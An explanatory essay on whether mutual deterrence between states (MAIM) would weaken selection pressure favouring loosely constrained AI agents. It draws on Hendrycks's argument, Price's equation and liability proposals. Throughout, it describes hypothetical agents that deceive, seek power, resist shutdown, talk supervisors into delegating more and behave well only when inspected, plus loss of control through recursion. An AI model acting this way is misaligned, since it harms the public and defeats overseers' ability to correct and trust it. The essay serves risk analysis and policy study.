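# Whether deterrence between states can curb selection pressure among deployed AI agents

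## The selection argument and the deterrence proposal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, a company or a government to achieve a goal it has been given. It might write and run software, place orders, answer customers or direct other programs. Companies and governments keep the agents that serve them, drop the ones that don't, and copy the ones that work better for their competitors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that this process works like natural selection among living things, and that if nobody intervenes, the most successful agents will be ones that spread at human expense.

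Two years later Hendrycks published a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that great powers deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it could succeed. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

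The two arguments share an author and a general worry about losing control, but they involve different decision-makers. In the 2023 argument, many businesses, ministries and armies choose which agents to deploy, while in the 2025 proposal a few governments monitor a few enormous computing projects. It isn't obvious that deterring a government from a superintelligence project would change which agent an insurance company buys.

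### When natural selection applies

Evolution does not need genes, and biologists were working with natural selection decades before anyone understood the role of DNA. Hendrycks uses a test that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. It has three conditions: members of a population differ in their traits (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and members with different traits spread at different rates (differential fitness). Any population that meets all three will evolve, whether it consists of finches, songs or computer programs.

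Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a protected position, since certain websites required it and users could not remove it. It still lost users to Google Chrome because it grew slow and failed on newer sites, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. All this happened without browsers reproducing. Users switched programs, engineers imitated the winner, and after some years most browsers looked much like Chrome.

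Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because there will be many of them and they will work for different people and organizations. He thinks agents will spread gradually and improve as they go, and he doubts that a single system will leap overnight from incompetence to near-omnipotence, a common picture in earlier writing on AI risk. A person will adapt a general model to her habits, an army will adapt one for defence, and a corporation will adapt one to make money. Mixed populations also have advantages. A farmer who plants several varieties doesn't lose the whole field to one disease, and several models that pool their answers tend to be more accurate than any one of them alone.

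Hendrycks also describes a world where this condition would barely hold. A fictional laboratory, OpenMind, finds a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages anyone from building a rival. It becomes as dominant as Google is in search. Its researchers are careful and incorruptible, so nearly every agent in the world carries their good intentions. With one maker and more or less one design, there is little variation for selection to act on. Hendrycks considers this scenario highly improbable, but it shows how much his argument depends on there being many suppliers and many users under pressure.

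Retention is the easiest condition to meet. Developers copy a model exactly or update it piece by piece. Agents can learn by imitating earlier agents, and AIs may come to design their own successors. Even a team that trains a new model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. A generation is one round in which copies, updates or imitations of the more successful designs replace the rest. Hendrycks argues that inheritance still matters when AI changes fast, because a population that looks unrecognisable after a year has gone through many small inheritances in quick succession.

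Agents differ in fitness because they are products, and products spread at different rates. An agent can spread because it is useful or because it only seems useful. Training can produce the second kind, since people who reward answers they believe to be true will also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Other traits help a design last once someone has adopted it. An agent entangled in daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is simple to switch off, because removing it is a nuisance. An agent that gathers influence and resources can get more done for its owner, which also helps it spread. So some of the traits that make a design popular are good for people and some aren't, and customers may not be able to tell them apart.

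There is some mathematics behind this, which Hendrycks refers to without writing out. George Price's equation of 1970 describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the trait (say, how willing an agent is to deceive), w an individual's fitness (how many successors it leaves), W the average fitness, and d the difference between an individual's trait and that of its successors. Then:

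change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Neither term on the right side refers to genes. The first, the covariance, measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second, a fitness-weighted average, measures whether the trait changes during copying, as it would if developers trained some deceptiveness out of every new version. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero and only the covariance changes the trait's average.

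In an appendix, Hendrycks tightens the three conditions, following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait has to vary, the variation has to carry over without systematic bias, and the trait has to covary with fitness partly because it affects fitness. If reckless agents spread only because their makers happened to have large marketing budgets, recklessness would become more common without being selected for, and a buyer comparing two agents would have no reason to prefer the reckless one. Selection pressure here means whatever makes people copy, buy or imitate some agent designs more than others *because of* their traits.

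All this makes it close to certain that some selection will act on AI agents, but it leaves open how strong the selection is and which traits it rewards. Hendrycks agrees that the strength is an open question. He expects strong selection if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. A deterrence regime between states might have some effect on the last of these.

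### From competition to selfish agents

The danger of selection depends on what it rewards, and Hendrycks argues that it rewards selfishness. He uses the word as biologists do. A lion that takes over a pride often kills cubs fathered by other males, which makes their mothers ready to mate with him sooner. The behavior spread because lions that spared the cubs left fewer descendants. Likewise, an AI is selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. This definition is broad enough to include an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless, as much legal software has already done. Readers who take "selfish agents" to mean plotting machines will think the claim is stronger than it is in many of the cases it covers.

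He uses a story, which he calls hypothetical and far from certain, to explain how selfish agents could come to dominate. As agents become cheaper and more capable, competing companies hand them administration, communications and software development, then larger decisions. A company that holds back pays more for slower work and loses ground to one that doesn't. The same goes for countries.

Automation then reduces oversight through a series of steps, none of which looks foolish to the person taking it. At first people check what the agents produce, but after months or years without a correction, someone ends the checking to save money. Instructions also become less specific. Hendrycks imagines a firm whose AI has written targeted advertisements for a year from detailed human descriptions. The managers notice that they could ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The agent can pursue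 this open-ended goal better with a bank account, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and fire, so the firm grants these too.

Companies also limit what an agent may do to reach its goal, and Hendrycks calls these limits side-constraints. One firm tells its agent "don't break the law". A less responsible firm tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law", or even tells it to risk being caught as long as the fines stay below the profits. The agent with the weaker limit is a loosely constrained design, and on Hendrycks's account it will generally do better. It can do everything the law-abiding agent can do and more, so its best available option is never worse and sometimes better. It can gain this advantage even if it rarely breaks the law, as long as it can do so when that pays and nobody is looking.

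A loosely constrained agent's extra options are worth something only when the expected gain from breaking the law exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If detection is good and penalties are large, the agent has no edge and may be a liability to whoever runs it. Hendrycks's argument therefore assumes that enforcement against AI agents is patchy. This is a reasonable assumption for a new technology, but enforcement by courts and regulators could change.

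From here the undesirable traits build on one another. Agents that can mislead people or accumulate influence have more ways to succeed, and agents that resist being switched off stay around to keep succeeding. Companies with weaker products imitate the stronger ones, so the traits pass into the next generation. The traits also help to remove whatever control is left. A power-seeking agent persuades its supervisors to delegate more, and a self-preserving one convinces them that an easily reached off-switch makes it unreliable. Some agents become so deeply involved in power grids or financial systems that turning them off would do damage. Eventually AIs design new AIs. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could take minutes rather than the decades human generations take, which would allow a lot of selection within one human lifetime.

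The military version of the story is shorter and, I would guess, the one that most readers of the later deterrence proposal will recognise.

 

In a hypothetical war, commanders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They also believe they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does this. Hendrycks points out that people who see the war as a fight for survival may rationally accept the 10% risk. The enemy's commanders reason the same way, so both sides end up taking a risk that neither wanted.

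Hendrycks doesn't think the selection argument is weakened by the objection that people choose which AIs to use, much as dog breeders can choose gentle dogs. A manager who picks the agent that keeps the firm afloat has formal control over the choice but little freedom in making it. On his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, with humans as the instrument. He also doubts that cooperation will evolve among AIs as it did among people. Animals and humans return favours, but only to those with something to offer, and he expects people to have little that highly capable AIs want. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would resemble one another far more than they resemble us.

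Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The systems that replaced programs like it learn for themselves, perform better, and are much harder to understand. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. These examples support the claim that competition for performance has made AI systems less transparent and somewhat harder to control. They don't show that customers prefer agents with looser legal or moral limits, and for that Hendrycks relies on the argument about extra options. Critics have also questioned whether selection among agents must turn out badly.

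He does not present the outcome as inevitable. He discusses better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that screens an agent's planned actions, tools for inspecting a model's internals, and regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve aircraft designs before they enter service. He thinks all of these would help, but that competition would work against each of them. He therefore closes by urging companies and nations to recognise AI as a common threat and cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures", noting that in biology an external danger can bring rivals together.

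### The deterrence proposal

The 2025 proposal also relies on fear to produce restraint, but here states fear each other. The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter summary of the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes the dilemma a state faces when a rival is building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can use it to undermine other states' security, perhaps to the point of a strategic monopoly, which means complete and lasting dominance over them. If the rival loses control, the system endangers every state, including the one that built it. The threatened state has reason to stop the project in both cases, so it doesn't need to work out which is more likely.

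The problem is urgent because of a process called intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which each population of AIs designs the next. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, while a developer with one AI that does excellent research can run as many copies as its computers allow. If the copies made progress ten times faster, ten years of advances would arrive in one. A rival that started a few months behind could find the gap impossible to close, and the people supposed to be supervising would have a tenth of the time to notice that something had gone wrong. Recursion therefore makes both dominance and loss of control more likely, and a rival that waits to see the outcome may be too late to affect it.

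Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to act early, and they describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses. It begins with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along it is. The next step is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without revealing who did it. Overt cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on the project's datacentres, and finally wider hostilities that reach beyond AI projects. The more severe responses mostly serve to make the milder ones effective, because a government that expects its rivals to escalate if necessary has reason to doubt that its project would ever be finished.

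*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default, meaning that it already exists without a treaty. The paper argues that this follows from two current conditions. Powerful states have a strong motive to stop a rival from gaining a strategic monopoly, and big AI projects are exposed to spying and sabotage because they depend on large, fixed and complicated facilities. The paper recommends that states maintain this deterrence in three ways. They should agree on clear protocols for escalation, so that a minor act of sabotage doesn't set off a war by misunderstanding. They should be open enough about their AI infrastructure that rivals don't strike out of ignorance. And they should build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on a computing project would not also be an attack on a population.

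Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) as they guard classified intelligence, and make developers build in safeguards against malicious use. To stay competitive, states would bring AI into their weapons, intelligence work and command structures, manufacture chips at home, and cushion the economic disruption that automation causes. The strategy also includes legal frameworks that hold AI agents to the spirit of the law.

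That legal clause is the closest the 2025 strategy comes to addressing the agent told not to get caught breaking the law. An agent that respects the spirit of the law gives up the extra options that Hendrycks said would let loosely constrained designs win. But the same part of the strategy urges armies to adopt AI quickly, and military adoption under pressure helped drive events in the 2023 story.

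### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would survive long enough to retaliate in kind. The two can be compared using the definition of deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk. Under that definition, one party tries to dissuade another from some action by communicating a red line, meaning a stated limit, and credibly committing to penalize the other for crossing it.

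MAD and MAIM both fit this outline. In both, each side holds back because of what it expects the other to do, so the arrangement may hold even if the parties distrust each other completely. Both also depend on each side remaining vulnerable. MAD would have failed if one side had been able to shield its cities, and MAIM would fail if a state could hide its AI project or harden it against every kind of attack.

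Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, describes states threatening to preemptively sabotage any AI project that they see as an imminent threat to their survival. If the sabotage works, the feared event never happens. This makes the threat more credible in one respect. Strategists worried for decades about whether a leader would really retaliate after their country had been destroyed, since they would gain nothing by it. A leader who sabotages a rival's AI project does gain something, because the project stops or slows down.

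To act beforehand, though, the saboteur has to judge from incomplete intelligence that a project is about to become dangerous. Peter Wildeford makes this a main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is such a clear red line. AI projects advance gradually, and a datacentre training a superintelligence may look from outside much like one training a better customer-service model.

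The penalties also differ in size. Under MAD, the penalty was the destruction of a society, which nobody could accept as a routine loss. Under MAIM, at least at the lower levels of escalation, it is a spoiled project and lost time. Such threats are easier to believe, because states already spy on each other and attack each other's computer systems. They may also be easier to endure, since a government that loses a year's work to sabotage can repair the damage and start again. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would be willing to escalate further.

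### Erosion of control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also discuss the 2023 selection problem in their paper on deterrence between states. They describe an "erosion of control", the gradual loss of human authority as companies and militaries hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. The passage cites *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and describes the same mechanism as Hendrycks's story, in which each delegation is sensible taken alone but together they are hard to reverse. The paper proposes different responses to different threats.

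Erosion and recursion are different ways of losing control, and detecting them requires watching different things. Recursion would happen inside a few very large projects, perhaps over months, and a foreign intelligence service might hope to detect it. Erosion happens in offices and headquarters everywhere, over years, with no identifiable starting point. Hendrycks drew a similar distinction in the appendix to his 2023 paper, contrasting the view that only the AI in the leading laboratory's server room matters with his own concern about many agents acting in the world at the same time. MAIM, proposed later, is designed to deal with the AI in the server room.

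If great powers did deter one another from pursuing superintelligence, would the pressure that rewards selfish and loosely constrained designs among deployed agents weaken, strengthen, or stay about the same?

Selection pressure might become stronger under deterrence, in which case the two ideas conflict. States that can't safely race to superintelligence still want to be ahead, and the obvious way left to compete is to use existing AI more widely and quickly. The strategy's own advice on competitiveness encourages this. Companies and armies would then face more pressure to delegate to AI.

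Deterrence might weaken selection pressure, which would make it a complement to whatever else people do about selection. Hendrycks named international competition as one of the things that would make selection intense. If no state can expect to win everything by developing advanced AI first, governments have less reason to use the race to excuse their companies from safety rules, and regulators have more time to write good ones.

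Or deterrence might leave the selection pressure largely unchanged, because deterrence and selection act at different stages. Threats between states would govern whether anyone builds a superintelligence, while domestic law, through liability, licensing and enforcement, would govern which released agents companies can profitably use.

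## What would count as curbing selection, with a worked example

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection occurs, but the argument about deterrence is about how strong selection is and which traits it favors. Suppose a deterrence regime takes hold, and loosely constrained agents become common in fifteen years instead of eight. Some people would call that a success and others a delay, even if they agreed on all the facts. Anyone who claims that deterrence curbs selection therefore needs to specify what quantity it changes.

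Price's equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, Cov(w, z) / W, and a transmission term, E(w × d) / W. If z is 1 for a loosely constrained ("loose") design and 0 for a strict one, the average of z is the share of loose designs in use.

For AI agents, the selection term reflects which designs companies and governments buy and copy. It is positive if loose designs leave more successors than strict ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if buyers are indifferent.

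The transmission term covers what happens when developers retrain a design or users modify it. Retraining can remove looseness, but it can also unintentionally add some. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that lose their safety training as they train on data they generated, and then carry out harmful instructions they used to refuse. An agent can also learn to give unnecessary refunds because its memory links refunds with high satisfaction ratings.

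The two terms can have opposite effects, so a falling share of loose designs doesn't prove that selection has eased. Developers might be repairing each version while customers still prefer the loose ones. Selection pressure would then be as strong as before, and the share would climb again if the repairs stopped.

Gardner (2020) emphasises in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing. Critics had compared it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Price's equation doesn't predict whether threats between states will change which agent an insurer buys, but it does identify what would have to change to curb selection.

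Gardner also points out that the equation has no term for competition over scarce resources. Selection continues even when every lineage is growing, provided some grow faster than others. Calmer relations between states would therefore reduce selection only if loose and strict designs began to spread at more similar rates.

### Two designs and some invented numbers

The economist Tyler Cowen has called for a formal model of the risks from AI. The example here is far smaller, and it uses invented round numbers.

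Suppose that 5% of the agents in a market are loose and the rest are strict. A loose design leaves 110 successors for every 100 that a strict one leaves, and a generation lasts three months. Copying is faithful, so the transmission term is zero.

In the first generation, average fitness is 1.005 and the covariance is 0.00475. Dividing one by the other gives a rise of about half a percentage point, from 5% to 5.47%. It is easier to follow the process over many generations using odds, meaning the share of loose designs divided by the share of strict ones. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each generation multiplies them by 1.1:

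odds after t generations = (5/95) × 1.1^t

Biologists use the same formula for competing microbes. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies it to two strains of a bacterium that lives inside fruit-fly cells.

Loose designs make up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.1^t equals 19. That takes about 31 generations, or 7.7 years. They reach 95% after another 31 generations.

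Growth is slow at first and fastest in the middle, where the loose share rises by about 2.4 points per generation. Price showed why by rewriting the selection term as a product, which Gardner explains as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. The slope measures the fitness advantage of loose agents over strict ones. The variance measures how mixed the population is. Here it equals the loose share times the strict share, which is 0.0475 at the start and 0.25 at the midpoint. When nearly every agent is strict, the variance is so small that even a large advantage raises the loose share only slightly each generation.

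### Speed, strength, direction and supply

Changing one number at a time gives quite different results:

| What changes | Odds multiply each generation by | Loose designs reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | after 31 generations, or 7.7 years |
| Generations last six months | 1.1 | after 31 generations, or about 15 years |
| The advantage falls to 5% | 1.05 | after 60 generations, or about 15 years |
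| A penalty cuts loose designs' spread by 12% | 0.968 | never |
| Loose designs start at 1% | 1.1 | after 48 generations, or 12 years |

Longer generations slow selection, for example when companies take longer to replace their software or regulators take longer to approve it. But buyers still prefer loose designs by the same margin, so the same outcome arrives later.

A smaller advantage weakens selection. The advantage might shrink if courts enforced existing law a little better, or if customers came to care a little more about how an agent gets its results. The resulting delay is almost identical to the one from longer generations, so you couldn't tell from the delay alone which had happened.

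Biologists have had trouble with this distinction too. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, noted that a rate of selection per hour for a gut bacterium can't be compared with a rate per day for a roundworm, and recommended measuring selection per generation.

The distinction matters for AI because generations may get much shorter. If agents design their successors and a generation lasts one day, loose designs reach half the population in a month with a 10% advantage, or in two months with a 5% advantage. A policy that delayed this by seven years when generations were longer, by slowing replacement or weakening the preference for loose designs, would then delay it by weeks at best.

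A penalty can change the direction of selection. If enforcement cuts the spread of loose designs by 12%, perhaps because firms caught using them lose contracts, the designs' advantage shrinks from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.88 = 0.968. The odds of a loose design then fall every generation, and after 31 generations the share of loose designs has dropped from 5% to about 2%. Shorter generations help in this case because each one reduces that share further.

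In this example, the penalty must cut the spread of loose designs by more than one-eleventh, or about 9%, to reverse selection. A 5% penalty leaves the ratio at 1.045, and loose designs still reach half the population after about 67 generations. The threshold applies to the average penalty across all loose designs, including those that nobody catches, so a punishment that sounds severe may only weaken selection. If inspectors catch one in five loose designs each generation, the penalty must cut a caught design's spread by more than 45% to reverse selection. If they catch one in ten, the cut must exceed 90%, which is close to taking the design off the market.

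The curb on selection also has to last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models people and AIs as two populations evolving together, finds that once restrictions on deployment disappear, selection again favours whatever gives the greatest reproductive advantage. In the two-design example, lifting the penalty after 31 generations would put loose designs back on course to reach half the population about ten years later. The paper also suggests why people might lift it. If everyone shares the benefits of keeping AIs aligned, each person gains by leaving the burden to others, and the human behaviour that sustains alignment may die out.

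The remaining lever is the supply of variants, meaning which designs enter the market. Licensing before release would restrict that supply, as would security that stops people from stealing a model and removing its limits. Cutting the loose designs' starting share from 5% to 1% delays the midpoint by about 17 generations. If loose designs were kept out completely, selection could not increase their share, however much buyers wanted them.

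Leaks are a serious problem for this lever because they bring the transmission term back in. If the 12% penalty is in force but careless retraining turns 1% of strict designs loose each generation, the loose share after 31 generations is about 20%, compared with 2% without leaks. It eventually settles near 31%, which is the leak rate divided by the disadvantage (0.01 / 0.032). If only one strict design in a thousand turned loose each generation, the share would settle at about 3%. A government could therefore reverse selection and still end up with many loose agents because it neglected what happens when people update them.

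Hendrycks expected selection to be intense when adaptation is fast, AIs are many and varied, and competition is fierce. These conditions correspond to speed, supply and strength. He lists no separate condition for direction, although his proposals for regulation would affect it.

People can still move all four levers. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, at least at first, humans will decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. This may change if AIs gain more control over their own development.

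Fully curbing selection would mean pushing the ratio below 1 and keeping it there. Weakening selection achieves less, but it still gives every other safeguard more time. Slowing selection also gives them more time, though that gain is easier to lose. Restricting supply can do more than any of these if it is nearly complete, but rather little if it leaks. To count as curbing selection, a threat to sabotage a superintelligence project would have to change at least one of these quantities for agents in ordinary use.

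### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that loose designs keep the same advantage forever, but real advantages shift. Chevin distinguishes selection that changes with the size of a population from selection that changes with its mix. Either could happen with AI agents. Loose designs might lose their edge once they became common enough for banks and regulators to look for their tricks. Or their edge might grow if honest firms concluded that everyone else was cheating and stopped asking questions.

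Crises could matter more than gradual change. Suppose that for one year, during a military emergency, loose designs spread 50% faster instead of 10%. Over that year's four generations, their odds would grow about fivefold, raising their share of the population from 5% to 21%. At the ordinary 10%, the same rise would take 17 generations, or more than four years. An average taken over calm years would not capture this effect, and a policy that worked only in calm years would not prevent it.

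The example also follows a single trait, whereas buyers choose whole agents. An experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. It used populations of twenty agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

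In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes were free, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. Agents that ran out of money left the market. The experimenters replaced them with new agents, each using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. They never told the agents about the payment rules and gave them no feedback.

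When mistakes were penalized heavily, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When token use was penalized heavily, the agents gradually came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The model makes more mistakes when it does less working, so selection for short answers increased errors even though wrong answers weren't rewarded. By the end, some of the surviving prompts told the agent to be a "silent calculator".

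Pilgrim and colleagues also measured what copying did by itself. In a third set of runs, they removed two agents at random each round, which took away selection but kept the rewording. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it might mean that the rewording tended to make prompts more careful. Judged against these runs, selection accounted for three of the four changes, which were both changes in accuracy and the drop in token use. It didn't clearly account for the fourth, the rise in token use when mistakes were expensive.

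The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted. It shows that selection can damage a trait that nobody rewarded, but not how often this happens in real markets. Still, most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect some pressure towards cheap answers. Scarcer computing would presumably add to that pressure. A policy could therefore make agents more law-abiding but less careful, and a count of loose designs would record only the improvement in law-abidingness.

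Buyers and inspectors often can't see looseness, but the two-design example assumes that penalties can reach it. The token market had a similar gap, since customers paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment. An agent that recognises an inspection could restrain itself in the same way. Loose designs that behave well under inspection would then escape the penalties and keep their full 10% advantage.

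## The view that deterrence and domestic law handle different stages

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never claimed that threats of sabotage would decide which agents companies buy. Their paper matches each threat to a response of its own, and it splits loss of control over AI into three threats that need different tools:

| Threat | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an intelligence recursion | AIs design their successors so fast that the developer can no longer steer the result | Deterrence (MAIM) |
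| Unleashed agents | Someone releases a capable agent that nobody supervises | Nonproliferation |
| Erosion of control | Companies and armies hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Competitiveness, through forecasts and fiduciary duties |

Fiduciary duties are the obligations a lawyer owes a client, or a trustee owes the person whose money they manage. These duties have nothing to do with sabotage, and the strategy's defenders can say that this is deliberate. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction was meant to prevent war between governments, while domestic regulators handled the safety of nuclear power stations. Similarly, a government worried about a rival's giant datacentre could leave an insurance company's software to domestic courts.

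Hendrycks sorted dangers this way in a Lawfare podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). His interviewer suggested that superhuman AI skill in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks answered that it would depend on the skill. He said biological weapons appeal mostly to terrorists and other weak actors, so great powers have reason to cooperate in keeping them scarce. An AI that could find submarines, or make missile defence work, would threaten the nuclear balance and might well provoke sabotage.

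The paper treats erosion of control as a matter of competitiveness, which may seem odd because competition causes the erosion. Its best argument is that an economy run by agents nobody can trust won't stay competitive for long. Hendrycks made a similar point in the interview, calling legal restrictions on agents reasonable and necessary for long-term economic stability. That may be true of a country over twenty years, but it gives a firm that might go bankrupt next spring little reason to restrain its agents, so the law also has to change what is profitable for the firm.

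### Duties for individual agents

The strategy would hold agents to three duties that the law already imposes on people in various roles: to take reasonable care not to harm the public, not to lie, and to be loyal to the principal, meaning the person or organization the agent works for.

Reasonable care comes from tort law, which requires people who carelessly injure others to compensate them. A court asks whether a sensible person would have taken the same risk, so nobody has to list in advance everything an agent must not do. This suits an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law", which would otherwise look for harmful things that no statute mentions. In the two-design example, damages penalize the spread of loose designs. Small or rare awards would weaken selection for those designs, and large and frequent ones could reverse it. To win damages, a victim has to notice the harm, show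 which agent caused it, and find somebody with money to sue.

Hendrycks warned in the interview that AI companies might disclaim responsibility for what customers tell their agents to do, even when the agents run on the companies' own servers. He expects tort law to counter this. Companies would then have to watch their agents more closely, and costs would rise slightly as they tried to pass the liability to insurers. He thinks the conflict between safety and competitiveness is exaggerated for chatbots, because testing them for malicious uses takes about a week. He accepts that agents could involve a real trade-off between safety and getting the technology to everyone quickly.

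If customers are liable, they have a reason to buy strict designs, which shrinks the advantage of loose ones. If developers are liable, they have a reason not to sell loose designs to anyone, which cuts the supply. Developer liability looks like the stronger tool, but it fails when someone downloads a model, removes its limits and passes it on anonymously.

The duty not to lie targets a trait that Hendrycks expected selection to reward. To prove a lie, an investigator must show that the agent had information contradicting what it told someone. That could be easier with software than with people, because an operator can log everything the agent reads and writes, but an operator who profits from the lies has a reason not to keep the logs. The duty also doesn't rule out misleading by omission, so selection could favor agents that mislead that way over agents that lie.

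Customers want loyalty, which gives it an advantage over the other two duties. No firm would knowingly pay for an agent that steers purchases towards its own maker or resists being switched off, so buyers would do some of the enforcing themselves. Selection would then work against the self-serving traits that buyers could see, but someone would have to audit the agents for the rest.

But a loyal agent may still harm everyone else. An agent that dumps waste illegally, hides the evidence and saves its employer a lot of money has arguably served its principal well. Care for the public therefore has to outrank loyalty when the two conflict, just as a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. If lawmakers enforced loyalty and neglected care, they would help loosely constrained designs spread by making them more trustworthy to the people who profit from them.

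A good forecast could show managers where a series of sensible delegations leads before they take the next step. It wouldn't need a court to enforce it, but it would help only if managers were free to act on it. A manager whose competitors are all delegating may believe the forecast and delegate anyway. A forecast therefore moves none of the four levers by itself, although it could show a regulator when to use one.

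### Identification, insurance and collateral

All of these duties depend on an injured person being able to find someone to hold responsible, which may be difficult when thousands of agents deal with one another. The strategy therefore proposes giving each agent an ID that ties it to a legal entity with real people behind it, such as a registered company. Insurance, reputation systems and collateral would build on the same link.

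IDs make loose designs easier to catch. In the two-design example, if inspectors catch only one loose design in ten, they must cut the spread of each one they catch almost to zero. If IDs let them catch one in two, a cut of about 18% is enough, and a court could plausibly impose that without bankrupting anyone. But banks, marketplaces and websites would have to refuse agents without valid IDs, and a single big marketplace that didn't check for IDs would give anonymous agents somewhere to do business.

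Insurance can impose a cost before any harm occurs. An insurer that could tell loose designs from strict ones would charge more for the loose ones, so even owners whose agents never get caught, and who would therefore escape penalties, would pay the higher premium. The government would have to make insurance compulsory, since otherwise the firms with the loosest agents would go without. Insurers would also have to recognize a loose design even when the agent behaves well under inspection, and the Volkswagen case suggests how hard that can be.

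Reputation systems use records of past conduct to steer business towards better agents. They can shift the direction of selection with little effort, since enforcement only requires other people to refuse to deal with a known cheat. However, the record has to follow the agent. If an owner can retire a disgraced agent and register the same design under a new name, the bad reputation has little effect on him. The useful ratings would come from the people an agent dealt with on its clients' behalf, since the clients themselves may be happy with a loosely constrained agent.

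Collateral is money that an agent's owner deposits in advance and loses if the agent misbehaves. It helps when owners couldn't pay damages or would vanish before a trial. The deposit has to be large because detection is imperfect. If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating and gets caught one time in ten, a deposit below $10,000 leaves cheating profitable on average. A bank could afford such deposits more easily than a small shop, so collateral might also reduce the number of people who can deploy agents, perhaps by more than intended.

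The remaining threat, unleashed agents, depends almost entirely on how many people can release a dangerous one. Nonproliferation measures would reduce that number by preventing leaks, whereas IDs and insurance deal with agents whose owners want to take part in the legal economy.

A country could adopt every one of these measures without threatening anybody's datacentre, and two great powers could deter each other perfectly without adopting any of them. If the division of labour is strict, domestic law curbs selection pressure and MAIM does not. MAIM's proponents can accept this and still defend it as a good answer to a different problem, but they can also make a bolder claim.

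### How deterrence might buy time

The bolder claim is that deterrence makes the domestic work possible by delaying the point when it is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects, and the conflict that would come with them, "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

For agents in ordinary use, deterrence would help mainly by limiting the speed of selection. An intelligence recursion could cut a generation from months to days, so preventing one would keep selection slow enough for legislators to follow. In the two-design example, loose designs make up about 14% of the market after three years. If a recursion then cut a generation to one day, loose designs would reach half the market in 19 days. No parliament could respond in that time, and a court probably could not either.

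Deterrence might also make governments less willing to gamble. Hendrycks's commanders gambled on autonomous weapons because they thought the alternative was certain defeat. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has little to gain from such a gamble, and less reason to fear that a rival's gamble will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence helps even if a state insists on pursuing superintelligence. Rivals would tie their most severe threats to the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, so the state would have reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protecting its project.

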